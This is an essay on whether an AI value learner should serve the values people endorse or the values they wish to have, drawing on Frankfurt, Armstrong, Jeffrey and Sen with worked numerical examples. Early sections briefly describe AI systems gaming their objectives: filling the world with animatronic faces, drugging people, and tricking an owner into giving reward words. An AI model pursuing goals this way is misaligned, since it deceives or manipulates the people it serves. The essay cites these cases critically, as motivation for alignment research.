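# Which higher-order attitudes an AI value learner should follow: the values people endorse or the values they want to have

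## Value learners and attitudes towards one's own values

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people value from evidence, such as their choices and words, and acts on its current estimate. AI safety researchers proposed such systems because nobody knows how to write down human values fully enough for a powerful machine to pursue them safely. People also approve of some of their own values, disown others, and want some that they lack. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving gone, and someone who feels little for her neighbours may wish that she cared about them. These attitudes are higher-order because they concern the person's own first-order values and desires, which are about things in the world, such as the cigarette or the neighbours. A value learner could serve the values that people hold and do not disown, or the values that they want to have, and the two policies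 can lead to different actions.

### Why designers would rather have a machine learn values

The case for value learning starts with the harm a system could do without it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer by finding a process that clears cancerous cells from the body without harming the patient. The task doesn't rule out stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere with robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people to experiment on. It wouldn't help much if the system could work out what its designers had meant. Soares points out that humans understand what natural selection "meant" sexual pleasure for, but still use contraceptives.

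Simple goals that sound benevolent do no better. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard suggested training a recogniser of positive human emotion, from faces, voices and body language, and then building a system that brings about as much of it as possible. Soares replies that the highest-scoring world would be full of small, easily made animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. The goal counts happy-looking human-shaped objects but does not specify their size or moral worth, so an optimiser will vary both in whatever way raises the count. Patching the goal does not help for long. If it requires real humans, the system can drug them, and if it also forbids drugs, the system can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains directly. Hibbard has since accepted the criticism. Much weaker optimisers already find solutions of this kind. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm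 to evolve an oscillating circuit, and the algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, doubts that designers could simply write a better goal, because philosophers cannot agree on how to paraphrase happiness in equally abstract words, let alone in code. Nobody can write out an explicit rule for spotting a cat in a video stream either, but engineers can train programs to do it. Soares proposes the same indirect approach for values.

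### How a value learner works

A system can learn from people's reactions without being a value learner. If an owner keeps calling certain actions "friendly", a reinforcement learner, which maximises a reward signal, may come to treat hearing the word as its goal. It would then benefit from tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something it can't observe directly, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable. This contrast comes from *Superintelligence 21*, a reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

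The basic design is due to Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. In the passage that LessWrong's *Value Learning* quotes, Dewey gives the agent a whole pool of utility functions (rules that score possible outcomes) in place of a single one, together with a probability for each in the light of what the agent has observed and done so far. Bostrom adapted the proposal into a design he calls AI-VL, which Petersen writes as follows:

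$$\hat U(w)=\sum_{U_i\in\mathcal U}U_i(w)\,P(\nu(U_i)\mid w)$$

Here $w$ is a possible world, $\mathcal U$ is the set of candidate utility functions, and $U_i(w)$ is the score that candidate $U_i$ gives to that world. The term $\nu(U_i)$ stands for the proposition that $U_i$ meets the "value criterion", meaning that it is the correct function to aim at. The learner weights each candidate's score by the probability that the candidate is correct if $w$ is the actual world, then adds up the results. In Petersen's illustration, it might assign a probability of 3 per cent to $U_1$ and 17 per cent to $U_2$, so its estimate begins $0.03U_1+0.17U_2$ and continues through the other candidates. Since it is also uncertain which world an action would lead to, it then averages over worlds and takes the action with the highest expected score.

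A case with two candidates shows the arithmetic. A household assistant fills the weekly shopping order for Nora, who smokes. The candidate $U_1$ scores a week with cigarettes at 8 and a week without them at 2. The candidate $U_2$ scores the same weeks at 0 and 6. Suppose that each order is certain to produce its week, and that the probabilities are the same in both worlds: 0.7 for $U_1$ and 0.3 for $U_2$. Then

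$$\hat U(\text{cigarettes})=0.7\times 8+0.3\times 0=5.6$$

$$\hat U(\text{none})=0.7\times 2+0.3\times 6=3.2$$

and the assistant orders cigarettes. (The averaging takes for granted that both functions use a common scale. Triple every score in $U_2$, which leaves its ranking of the two weeks intact, and the week without cigarettes comes out ahead, at 6.8 to 5.6.)

The probabilities shift as evidence arrives, but the criterion $\nu$ stays fixed. In Bostrom's example of a criterion, the goal is to realise whatever values he has described inside an envelope. The learner's guesses about the contents may change completely, but its goal stays the same. Petersen suggests that a more down-to-earth criterion would be to do what humans find most rewarding, and to infer this from their behaviour, with some weight on what they report about themselves, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.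 He concedes that no computer could run AI-VL as it stands, and that the design moves much of the original problem into specifying the criterion.

### What the formula leaves open when a person is divided

Nora now tells the assistant that she wishes she did not want cigarettes. How far this should move the probabilities depends on the criterion. If $\nu$ picks out the function that best describes what moves Nora to act, the probability of $U_1$ might fall only from 0.7 to 0.65, since plenty of smokers make such remarks and go on smoking. Cigarettes still score higher, by 5.2 to 3.4. If $\nu$ instead picks out the function that Nora would like to govern her choices, the same remark is strong evidence against $U_1$. If its probability drops to 0.2, the week without cigarettes scores higher, by 5.2 to 1.6. The candidate functions and the assistant's evidence are the same in both cases.

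This problem differs from plain ignorance. Soares asks how a system could learn to act as intended when its operators have poor introspective access to their own goals. A better model of the operators might help in that case, but it would not help with Nora. After ten years of observation, the assistant could be surer of both what motivates her and what she would like to be motivated by, and the two might still conflict.

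A learner that is also left uncertain about the criterion would need some standard for settling it. Petersen sets out an old argument, with roots in Aristotle and Hume, that no system can learn its final goal. Learning means adjusting something in response to error, and error can only be judged against a standard, so whatever the system adjusts in this way was already a means of meeting that standard. If a learner moves from "what drives her" to "what she wants to drive her" because of something it has observed, it is applying a further criterion, which somebody must have chosen. Petersen replies that a final goal can start out vague and grow more specific as the system seeks overall coherence among its goals and beliefs. That may be so, but it is hard to see how coherence alone would settle what goes in Nora's shopping order, since she could become coherent either by giving up cigarettes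 or by giving up her regret about them.

Standard accounts of value learning leave this point out because they treat a person's values as one thing. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a value as a pair, an outcome and the person's valuation of it. The pairs make up a single function, which the person reveals to the AI through behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates a similar principle behind assistance games, a framework in which a robot starts out uncertain about a human's preferences and learns them while helping. The principle is that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences. But Nora's smoking and her complaint about it are both behaviour.

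More recent work has begun to raise this problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that if preferences operate at several layers, it is unclear which layer should count as authoritative. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) similarly objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, treats all feedback alike, whether it reflects a deep moral commitment or a surface preference.

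### Frankfurt's vocabulary

The terms philosophers use for people like Nora come largely from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their wills.

A first-order desire, in his usage, is a desire to do or not to do something. People have many such desires at once, which may conflict, and they may be unaware of them or wrong about them. A person's *will* is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act, or would if the occasion arose. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. A second-order *volition* is more demanding, because the person must want a particular first-order desire to be their will.

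Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to move one to act. In his example, a physician who treats narcotics addicts thinks he would help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to have a desire for the drug, but he does not want it to move him to act, and may even arrange things so that he could not act on it. He therefore has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Another man wants the desire to concentrate on his work to be what moves him. According to Frankfurt, this man must already have some desire to concentrate, because one cannot coherently want a desire to prevail among one's motives if it is not there. The physician, however, may have no desire for the drug at all.

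Three addicts complete the picture. They share the same physiological condition, and all of them take the drug.

- The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to be his will. When the craving defeats him, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moved him.
- The wanton addict has the craving and perhaps a conflicting desire too, but does not care which of them wins. A *wanton*, for Frankfurt, is any creature with first-order desires and no second-order volitions. The class takes in young children and all non-human animals that have desires. A wanton can be perfectly good at reasoning about how to get what it wants.
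- The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If the craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

A learner that recorded only the drug-taking could not tell these men apart.

For Frankfurt, a second-order volition is a preference, not a moral verdict, and people may form one capriciously or on no particular basis. They may also have conflicting higher-order desires. In *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, Stump (1988) borrows Verkhovensky from Dostoyevsky and supposes that he wants to have a desire to gamble, because it will make his friends like him, and also wants not to have it, because stamping it out will win a lady's admiration. Stump uses "second-order volition" more strictly than Frankfurt, only for higher-order desires that succeed in shaping the will, so the unwilling addict who gives in has only a second-order desire.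 Frankfurt's broader sense suits the present question better, because a value learner has to decide how to treat Nora's wish to be rid of her craving even if that wish never succeeds. The wish may not deserve special weight, however. Watson objects that higher-order desires are just more desires, with no authority unless the person identifies with them in turn.

### Four cases and a fifth

Here, a first-order value is anything a person values or desires about the world, including cravings. A person may or may not have a given first-order value, and may or may not want to have it, which gives four cases.

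| | Wants to hold it | Does not want to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Holds the value** | *Endorsed*: a parent values time with her family and is glad that she does | *Disowned*: the unwilling addict's craving |
| **Lacks the value** | *Desired*: someone indifferent to her neighbours wishes that she cared about them | *Neither held nor wanted*: generosity, for Scrooge before the ghosts arrive |

In the upper right-hand cell, "does not want to hold it" may mean that the person wants to be rid of the value, as the unwilling addict does, or only that the person has never formed a view about it. The wanton addict's craving is of the second kind, and so, presumably, are many ordinary values of people who are not wantons, such as a liking for strong tea or for films on a Saturday. It would be odd to say that someone disowns these values, so a value held with no attitude towards it needs to be a separate,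 fifth case.

A person can want to have a value without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's physician wants to feel the desire for a drug but not to be guided by it, so a learner that gave him the drug for that reason would have badly misunderstood him. The cases that matter here are those in which the person wants to hold the value and have it guide what they do. Sometimes the person already holds the value, but more weakly than they would like, as with the man who wants to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt would say that this man has a second-order volition. Sometimes the person lacks the value altogether, and then Frankfurt's definitions allow only a second-order desire, which he mentions mainly to set it aside. His essay therefore provides terms for describing the choice a value learner faces, but does not discuss that choice. The closest thing to it in the alignment literature is Stuart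 Armstrong's distinction, in his work on meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences), between factors in a person's decisions that the person does not endorse and standards that the person wants to meet.

The *endorsement rule* is the policy of serving the values a person now holds, except those the person disowns. The *desired-values rule* is the policy of serving the values a person wants to have, whether or not the person holds them yet. The unwilling addict does not help to decide between them, because the learner disregards his craving under both rules. Under both, it also serves the parent's attachment to her family and has no reason to promote generosity on behalf of the unreformed Scrooge. The rules differ over values that a person wants but lacks, which only the desired-values rule serves. They also differ over values that a person holds without any attitude towards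 them, which the endorsement rule serves but the desired-values rule, read literally, gives the learner no reason to serve. When a person holds a value too weakly by their own standards, both rules can count the value but give it different weights.

Some arguments about alignment already appeal to what people aspire to. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper that opposes aligning AI to aggregated human preferences, defends minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness on the grounds that people aspire to these when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. This leans towards the desired-values rule, although what people want an AI to be like is a separate question from what they want to value themselves.

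Suppose, finally, that Nora's assistant also plans her weekends. She likes films and has never considered whether she should. She is indifferent to her neighbours but wishes she cared about them. One Saturday she is free to either see a film in town or help clean up her street, which would currently bore her. The endorsement rule favours the film, while the desired-values rule favours the clean-up because it serves a concern for her neighbours that she wants but does not yet have.

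## What the two rules tell a learner to do

A learner can follow either rule by scoring the available options and choosing the one with the highest score. Both rules require a list of the person's values, a list of options, and a number $s_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for how well option $x$ serves value $i$. They differ in what else the learner has to find out about the person.

### The rules as procedures

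For the endorsement rule, the learner needs the weight $c_i$ that the person currently gives each value, and it needs to know which values the person disowns. It then takes these steps:

1. Set the weight of every disowned value to zero.
2. Leave all other weights as they are, including those of values the person has never thought about.
3. For each option, multiply each weight by how far the option serves that value, and add up the results.

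$$E(x)=\sum_i e_i\,c_i\,s_i(x)$$

Here $e_i$ is 0 if the person disowns value $i$ and 1 otherwise.

For the desired-values rule, the learner needs the weight $t_i$ that the person wants each value to have. Its list of values has to be longer, because it must include values that the person does not hold yet. A value that the person wants to be rid of gets a $t_i$ of zero. The learner then adds up as before:

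$$D(x)=\sum_i t_i\,s_i(x)$$

The current weights do not appear in this formula. Two people with opposite tastes would therefore get the same recommendations if they wanted to have the same tastes. If someone's values already have the weights he wants, the two rules give the same result.

In the design that Bostrom adapted from Dewey, $E$ and $D$ are two functions that the value criterion might pick out.

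### An evening with three options

In an invented case, Owen has a free evening and asks his assistant to suggest something to do. He currently gives short videos a weight of 5 but wishes he had no interest in them. He gives time with his family a weight of 3, which is the weight he wants it to have. He gives serious fiction a weight of 0.5 and would like that to be 4. The assistant has three options, each of which fully serves one of these values and does nothing for the other two, so an option's score is the weight of the value it serves.

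| Option | Current weights | Endorsement rule | Desired-values rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| Time with family | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| A serious novel | 0.5 | 0.5 | **4** |

An assistant that followed Owen's current weights would put on the videos. Under the endorsement rule he spends the evening with his family, and under the desired-values rule he reads the novel.

The assistant does not need precise numbers to get these results. The desired-values rule favours the novel as long as Owen wants fiction to count for more than 3, so he does not have to say whether he wants it at 4 or at 6, which few people could do. Whether the rules disagree depends on the available options. Suppose Owen could also read a novel aloud to his children, which serves family at 0.9 and fiction at 0.7. That option scores 3.05 under the endorsement rule and 5.5 under the desired-values rule,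 and ranks first under both. A learner that looks for more options may sometimes avoid having to choose between the rules.

Values that Owen has never examined are harder to handle. Say he also likes old westerns, with a weight of 4.5, and has never asked himself whether he should. The endorsement rule now favours a western. The desired-values rule has no $t_i$ for westerns, so its result depends on what the designer uses instead. If the designer uses zero, as on a literal reading of the rule, it still favours the novel. If the designer uses the current weight, it favours the western by 4.5 to 4, and a liking Owen has never considered outweighs a value he has thought about and wants to have.

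People may also want to care less about something without wanting to stop caring. If Owen wanted his interest in videos to fall to 2, he would not be disowning it, so the endorsement rule as stated would still count it at 5 and put on the videos. One fix is to count each value at the smaller of the weight he gives it and the weight he wants it to have, $\min(c_i,t_i)$. This leaves the original results unchanged and, with videos wanted at 2, favours the family again. A person's wishes can then lower a weight but never raise it, whereas under the desired-values rule they can do both.

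### Three ways to honour a value that someone wants

If Owen wishes he cared more about fiction, the assistant could act now as if he already did, help him start caring, or just make sure that he still can. His wish alone does not settle which of these the assistant should do, so it is not enough reason to hand him a novel tonight.

A learner that follows the formula for $D$ acts as if Owen cared. It recommends the novel, although by his present weights an evening with the novel is worth 0.5 and an evening of videos is worth 3. Whether that honours his wish depends on what he wants. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, and distinguishes this from desiring a desire, which concerns one's state of mind. In Ji's example, a killer who has decided not to kill may still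 wish that he did not have the urge. If Owen wants to be someone who chooses novels over videos, reading one tonight gives him what he wants even if it bores him. But if he wants to enjoy fiction, a dull evening with a novel may not bring him any closer to that.

An assistant that tried to help Owen acquire the value would compare the options by their effect on his later weights. Suppose that a demanding novel at the end of a long day would put him off and lower his weight for fiction from 0.5 to 0.4. The videos would leave it unchanged. An evening with the family, during which his daughter tells him the plot of the book she is reading, would raise it to 0.8. The assistant should then recommend the evening with the family, as it would under the endorsement rule, but for a different reason. With other numbers, it might recommend the novel or an option not on the list, such as a book of short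 stories. To predict these effects, it needs a causal model of how Owen's tastes develop, and $t_i$ contains no such information. Frankfurt's physician, who wants to have a craving but not to act on it, could accept this kind of help.

The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that people can acquire genuine desires on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a car salesman who makes himself like his brand's useless extras to help him in his job. When he is laid off, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. The salesman remembers how he came to like them and chooses not to act on that desire, so Millgram concludes that it was never genuine. On his view, a desire acquired this way succeeds only if the person forgets where it came from or also takes on the commitments that normally lie behind it. This is a real worry for an assistant that cultivates tastes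 on request, but the example may be persuasive largely because of the salesman's motive. He wanted to like the extras in order to sell cars, so he lost his reason for liking them when he lost his job. Owen wants to care about fiction for its own sake, and remembering that would give him no reason to disregard the taste once he had it.

Keeping the chance open asks much less of the assistant. It can choose by the endorsement rule, subject to a limit on how far its choices may reduce Owen's prospects of coming to care about fiction:

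$$\text{maximise } E(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{Owen comes to care about fiction}\mid x)\ge\theta$$

Someone has to set the threshold $\theta$. A single evening is unlikely to cross it, so the assistant recommends time with the family rather than the novel. The limit starts to matter over longer periods, because an assistant that stopped suggesting novels when Owen never picked them could end his chances of taking them up, even if none of its choices looked important.

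### Armstrong's two kinds of meta-preference

Armstrong's post *Learning (meta-)preferences* begins with kinds of irrationality that a learner cannot easily model as true preferences plus noise. People put off tasks they would generally prefer to get on with. Some are prejudiced and do not want to be. Young people do not want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. Armstrong criticises cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the human knows the true reward function and wants to maximise it. He argues that when what people say conflicts with what they do, a learner built this way could legitimately conclude that either one reveals their true preferences. Its conclusion depends on its model of human rationality, which cannot be accurate because people do not know their own reward function in the way the framework assumes.

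Armstrong proposes that the AI explicitly model people's meta-preferences and aim to follow them. He starts from revealed preferences and adds two categories. An *unendorsed factor* is something that can cause a person's decision but that the person does not want to have, such as prejudice or a bias that comes from worry. A *decision desideratum* is a property that a person's way of deciding lacks but that the person wants it to have. His example is short-term consistency over time. He adds that the line between the categories is not sharp, since one could equally describe inconsistency over time as the influence of an unendorsed factor, namely time.

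Unendorsed factors are close to disowned values, and Owen's liking for videos would be an unendorsed factor. Decision desiderata match desired values less closely, because a desideratum is a standard for how to decide, whereas Owen wants to care about something new. If we restated his wish as a standard, namely that he should give fiction more weight when choosing how to spend his evening, we could do the same with every desired value. All of them would then count as desiderata, and the category would no longer separate someone who wants to be consistent from someone who wants to love her neighbours.

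Armstrong then models a person's reward function using their revealed preferences and a bias term. Only the person's higher-order preferences determine the bias term, so nothing counts as a bias unless the person endorses calling it one at some level. For example, if Owen had no objection to his videos, the assistant could not treat them as a mistake because they are bad for him. The same test should also catch some of the learner's own errors. Human choices rarely fit a reward function, and a learner that must fit one anyway will end up with absurd explanations, such as that the position of Venus affects how much someone likes cigarettes. People would disown such factors as soon as they heard about them.

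When preferences at different levels conflict, Armstrong thinks some kind of weighting might be desirable, because a wish to stop procrastinating is good only if stopping does not reduce imagination too much. He does not see how the weighting would work, so he assumes that higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower-order ones. A third-order preference for imagination could still overrule part of the second-order wish to stop procrastinating. He allows one further level and stops there, since an endless series of levels might not converge. Strict precedence has the drawback of ignoring how strongly anyone feels. Owen's wish to be rid of the videos may be quite faint, but it would cancel his liking for them whether that liking was 5 or 500.

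A story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser shows why Armstrong wants more than two levels. Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders the apple. When the waitress tells him there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Many people would want to avoid deciding like this. They would endorse a standard on which a choice between two options does not depend on a third option that they don't choose.

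A dinner guest might take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to seem greedy. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If someone else has already taken the large slice, she takes the small one, because the medium one is now the largest. Her choice between medium and small depends on a slice she was never going to take, so she breaks the standard just as Morgenbesser did. At the second level, her politeness looks like a bias. Armstrong thinks her choice is perfectly reasonable and allows a third-level preference to endorse it over the standard. Because the higher level takes precedence, the learner goes back to treating her original preference as sound.

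A third level could work against Owen's wish in the same way. If he came to think that his interest in serious fiction was snobbery, and wanted to stop wishing for it, the learner would drop the target of 4 and leave fiction at 0.5. The videos would stay at zero unless his new attitude covered them too.

Armstrong suggests that the learner estimate what the reward function was from data it cannot influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. This does not fully prevent manipulation, because people know their own meta-preferences only imperfectly, and an AI that considers what they would have endorsed if asked can influence the answer through its choice of questions. In the long run, Armstrong wants an AI that could discover both the pie standard and the cake exception without help. Because the AI's model might leave out something important, he also wants its extrapolations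 to stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly. He set out a fuller scheme in a later research agenda.

### How Jeffrey and Sen represent such attitudes

Formal notation for these attitudes is older than value learning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey published "Preference among Preferences" in 1974 and included a revised version in the second edition of his book *The Logic of Decision* in 1983. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the main device, a connective written "Pref" that joins two sentences to make a longer one. Since "I smoke Pref I abstain" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "Pref". Jeffrey's example, as Ji reports it, is a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference:

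$$S\ \text{Pref}\ A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (A\ \text{Pref}\ S)\ \text{Pref}\ (S\ \text{Pref}\ A)$$

The two lines can both hold in Jeffrey's theory of desirability, though they may seem to contradict each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory defines a proposition's desirability as the average desirability of the possible worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probability. Invented figures for Nora, the smoker whose assistant does her shopping, can illustrate this.

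| What Nora prefers | What she does | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Smokes | 0.88 | 4 |
| Smoking | Abstains | 0.08 | 1 |
| Abstaining | Smokes | 0.02 | 2 |
| Abstaining | Abstains | 0.02 | 8 |

The worlds in which she smokes average 3.96, and those in which she abstains average 2.4. She therefore prefers smoking, mainly because she would probably still have the craving if she abstained. The worlds in which she prefers smoking average 3.75, and those in which she prefers abstaining average 5, so she would rather be someone who prefers abstaining. Both preferences fit within a single consistent ranking.

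For this week's shopping order, though, that ranking still puts cigarettes first. Nora's higher-order preference matters only when an action would change what she prefers, as a course to help her quit might. Jeffrey's framework thus fits helping someone acquire a value much better than it fits acting as if they already had it.

Jeffrey's notation also gives the same form to the attitudes of the smoker and Owen, whom the endorsement rule has to treat differently. Owen prefers an evening with his family to a novel, by 3 to 0.5, but would rather prefer the novel, by 4 to 3. The smoker wants to be rid of her taste for cigarettes, while Owen is happy with his attachment to his family and just wants to care about fiction more. A learner that had only the formulas could tell which ranking each of them wanted, which is what it needs to apply the desired-values rule, but not that the endorsement rule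 should drop the smoker's taste for cigarettes and keep Owen's attachment to his family.

The economist Amartya Sen makes a more structured proposal. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objects that economists give each person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect the person's interests, represent their welfare, sum up their idea of what should be done and describe their actual choices. He suggests ranking whole orderings against one another, in what he calls a meta-ranking. One moral outlook might rank the most moral ordering of actions first, the ordering that the person's choices actually follow second, the ordering by their own welfare (including the pleasures and pains of sympathy for others) third, and the ordering by their welfare without sympathy last. A meta-ranking can be incomplete, and it can express things other than morality, such as a political programme or the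 preferences someone would have preferred to have. Sen's examples include wishing that one liked vegetarian food more and wishing that one enjoyed smoking less. The first is a desired value and the second is close to a disowned one, but Sen does not need to separate them.

Unlike the formula for $D$, a meta-ranking of Owen's possible orderings includes his second-best options. He now ranks videos first, then family, then the novel. He would most like to rank the novel first, then family, then videos, and his second choice might be an ordering with family first and videos last. If his taste for fiction never develops, the assistant can still tell that losing interest in the videos would be an improvement by his own standards. However, a meta-ranking has no weights, so the assistant could not use it to work out how much boredom an evening with the novel was worth. The same technique can also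 rank orderings by morality or by class interest, so someone has to decide which meta-ranking the learner should consult.

Ji objects that Sen's version is technically just a first-order preference over numbers that represent how moral an outcome is. That is hard to reconcile with Sen's definition, in which people rank orderings of actions. Neither Jeffrey's nor Sen's framework distinguishes a preference someone has now from one they might grow into. The economics paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* comes closer. It distinguishes a person who alternates between several preferences, and identifies with some of them, from a person whose single preference changes with experience and who may or may not identify with the change. Sorting through several current preferences is much like applying the endorsement rule. Identifying with a change is closer to having a desired value, except that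 Owen's change has not happened yet.

Ji's own model brings in the menu. Its basic item is the act of choosing an option $x$ from a menu $A$, and a person who cares about outcomes as well as about the act of choosing values it at

$$U(x,A)=u(x)+v(x)-v(r(A))$$

Here $u$ scores the outcome itself, $v$ represents the preference the person thinks they should ideally have, and $r(A)$ is the option on the menu against which they judge their choice. A person can therefore take pride in giving up something tempting, but only when the temptation is on offer. While the menu stays the same, though, the last term is constant, and choices reveal only the sum of $u$ and $v$. Ji concludes that behaviour then cannot distinguish a second-order preference from a first-order one. The weights of 5, 3 and 0.5 that an assistant might infer from Owen's evenings could belong to a man with no ideals. They could also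 be the sum of ideals worth 0, 3 and 4 and tastes worth 5, 0 and −3.5, in which case he is already pushing himself towards the novel and still falling short.

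## Why a higher-order attitude should outrank a first-order one

Both rules let an attitude about a desire override the desire itself. Owen's wish to lose interest in short videos cuts their weight from 5 to zero. But that wish is itself a desire, so a learner could instead give it its own weight, say 2, and let it compete with his other desires. Anyone who defends the two rules has to explain why a desire with a weight of 2 should cancel one with a weight of 5 just because the weaker desire is about the stronger one.

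### Watson's objection

Frankfurt (1971) argues that when two desires conflict, a person identifies with the one he wants to be moved by, and this second-order volition makes that desire more truly his own. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replies that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so they only add more contenders to the conflict. He asks why someone could not be a wanton about second-order desires too, and not care which of them wins.

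Suppose Owen's colleagues discuss short videos at lunch. He wishes he had no interest in the videos, but he would also like to keep the interest so that he can join in. Both desires are second-order, so their rank cannot decide between them. He could look for a third-order desire, such as a preference for not choosing his tastes to suit his colleagues. But he may not have one, or he may have two that conflict, in which case he needs a fourth-order desire to decide between those.

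A learner can stop at some level, as Armstrong's does, but wherever it stops, no higher attitude endorses the topmost one. If an unendorsed third-level attitude can have authority, there must be some reason why an unendorsed first-level craving doesn't.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, finds a related gap in Frankfurt's original account, which treats desires of every order simply as states that move people to act. Someone who wants to act out of loyalty may also want to stay safe, which makes acting loyally harder. A turning tide likewise makes it harder for a sailor to reach harbour, but if he gets there anyway, nobody would say that he has overruled the tide. On this account, a second-order volition can oppose a desire but cannot show that the desire has no claim on what the person does.

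### Frankfurt's replies

Frankfurt anticipated the regress in the 1971 essay. He conceded that nothing limits the series in theory, and that only common sense and perhaps fatigue keep people from extending it for ever. His answer was that a person can end the series by *decisive commitment* to a first-order desire. The commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders because the person has decided that no further question about it remains. Watson calls this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher does not explain what gives the desire a special relation to the person. If commitment itself explains it, then the explanation doesn't need the orders of desire, since people mostly commit themselves to courses of action. Owen could commit himself to reading on weekday evenings without consulting any of his attitudes towards his own desires. Decisive commitment therefore ends the series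 without explaining why the stopping point has authority.

*Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters, 2016) traces Frankfurt's later replies. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compares a person reflecting on his desires to someone checking a sum. He could always check it again, but it is reasonable to stop once the results agree and he has no reason to expect another check to differ. Likewise, someone can stop reflecting when he finds no conflict in his higher-order attitudes and expects none. By deciding, he makes the desire fully his own. A person is *wholehearted* when he has no such conflict about what he wants to be moved by.

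This reply is better because it gives the person a reason to stop, but the comparison with adding up a sum is weaker than it looks. A sum has a correct total whoever adds it up, so agreement between checks is evidence that the total is right. If Owen reflects on his tastes five times and reaches the same view, that may show only that he has not changed. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) add that a person can decide to stop checking without judging that no conflict would ever turn up. If he has good reasons for that decision, the authority seems to come from those reasons. If he has none, Watson's objection applies again. Peeters reports that Frankfurt came to agree, in "The Faintest Passion" (1992), that the account had not prevented the regress.

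Wholeheartedness may not be good for people either. Freud's patient the Rat Man both loved and hated his father, and he repressed the hatred. The philosopher David Velleman argues that trying to cut himself off from this emotion made him ill, and that Frankfurt prescribes something very similar. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from consciousness, and that identification does not require this. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, challenges the ideal more directly, with cases in which ambivalence contributes to a person's wellbeing. A learner should therefore be slow to treat Owen's mixed feelings about his videos as a fault to repair.

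"The Faintest Passion" replaces the decision with *satisfaction*, which Frankfurt defines as a state of the whole mind consisting in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". A satisfied person is not restless about what moves him. This stops the regress, which arose because each attitude needed a higher one to support it. An absence of restlessness is not another attitude, so it needs no such support.

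The drawback is that people may also lack any inclination to change because they are worn out. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, notes that Velleman and Michael Bratman both raised this worry about second-order volitions, which can come from depression or ennui. Satisfaction seems even more vulnerable to it, since it requires less. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, accepts this consequence. He says people make a desire their own when they consent to it, whether they approve of it or consent in "weary resignation". Peeters objects that this is too weak to distinguish persons from other creatures, and that it fits badly with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active.

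Satisfaction also means that a value's authority need not come from a higher-order attitude. Frankfurt describes identification as the default condition, so easy that people generally fail to notice it. Owen's liking for old westerns, which he has never examined, is therefore already his own. This is probably the best support for the endorsement rule's treatment of unexamined values.

A desire loses this standing when the person resists it. In one of Frankfurt's examples, a father feels a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. Frankfurt argues that the father has no reason to kill his son, because he has given the desire no place in his priorities, not even a low one. Frankfurt thinks it preposterous to say that the father has a weak reason, which his better reasons outweigh. The endorsement rule therefore gives a disowned value zero weight instead of merely reducing its weight.

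A learner that followed this account would look for signs that people resist a desire, such as Owen deleting a video app for the second time, and for steps they take to maintain one. According to Frankfurt, people who *care* about something want to go on wanting it, and take steps to refresh the desire if it fades. If Owen books a weekend away with his children whenever work has left him little time for them, he probably cares about them in this sense. By contrast, someone who flicks away a crumb is content to want to do so but would not mind losing the desire.

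Satisfaction favours the endorsement rule over following values that a person merely wants to have. Frankfurt holds that things are important to people only because of what they actually care about, and that nobody can have a new will just by asking for it. Owen may be perfectly satisfied with his wish to care more about fiction, in that he has no inclination to drop it. That makes the wish his own, but he still does not care much about fiction.

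### What other accounts would have a learner look for

Watson replaces orders of desire with a distinction between desiring something and judging it worthwhile. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees no value, not even a small one, in the injury when he considers what to do. Watson contrasts two men who abstain from sex. One has chosen celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him but regards giving up sex as a loss. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. Giving sexual desire zero weight would suit the second man but ignore the loss that the first recognises.

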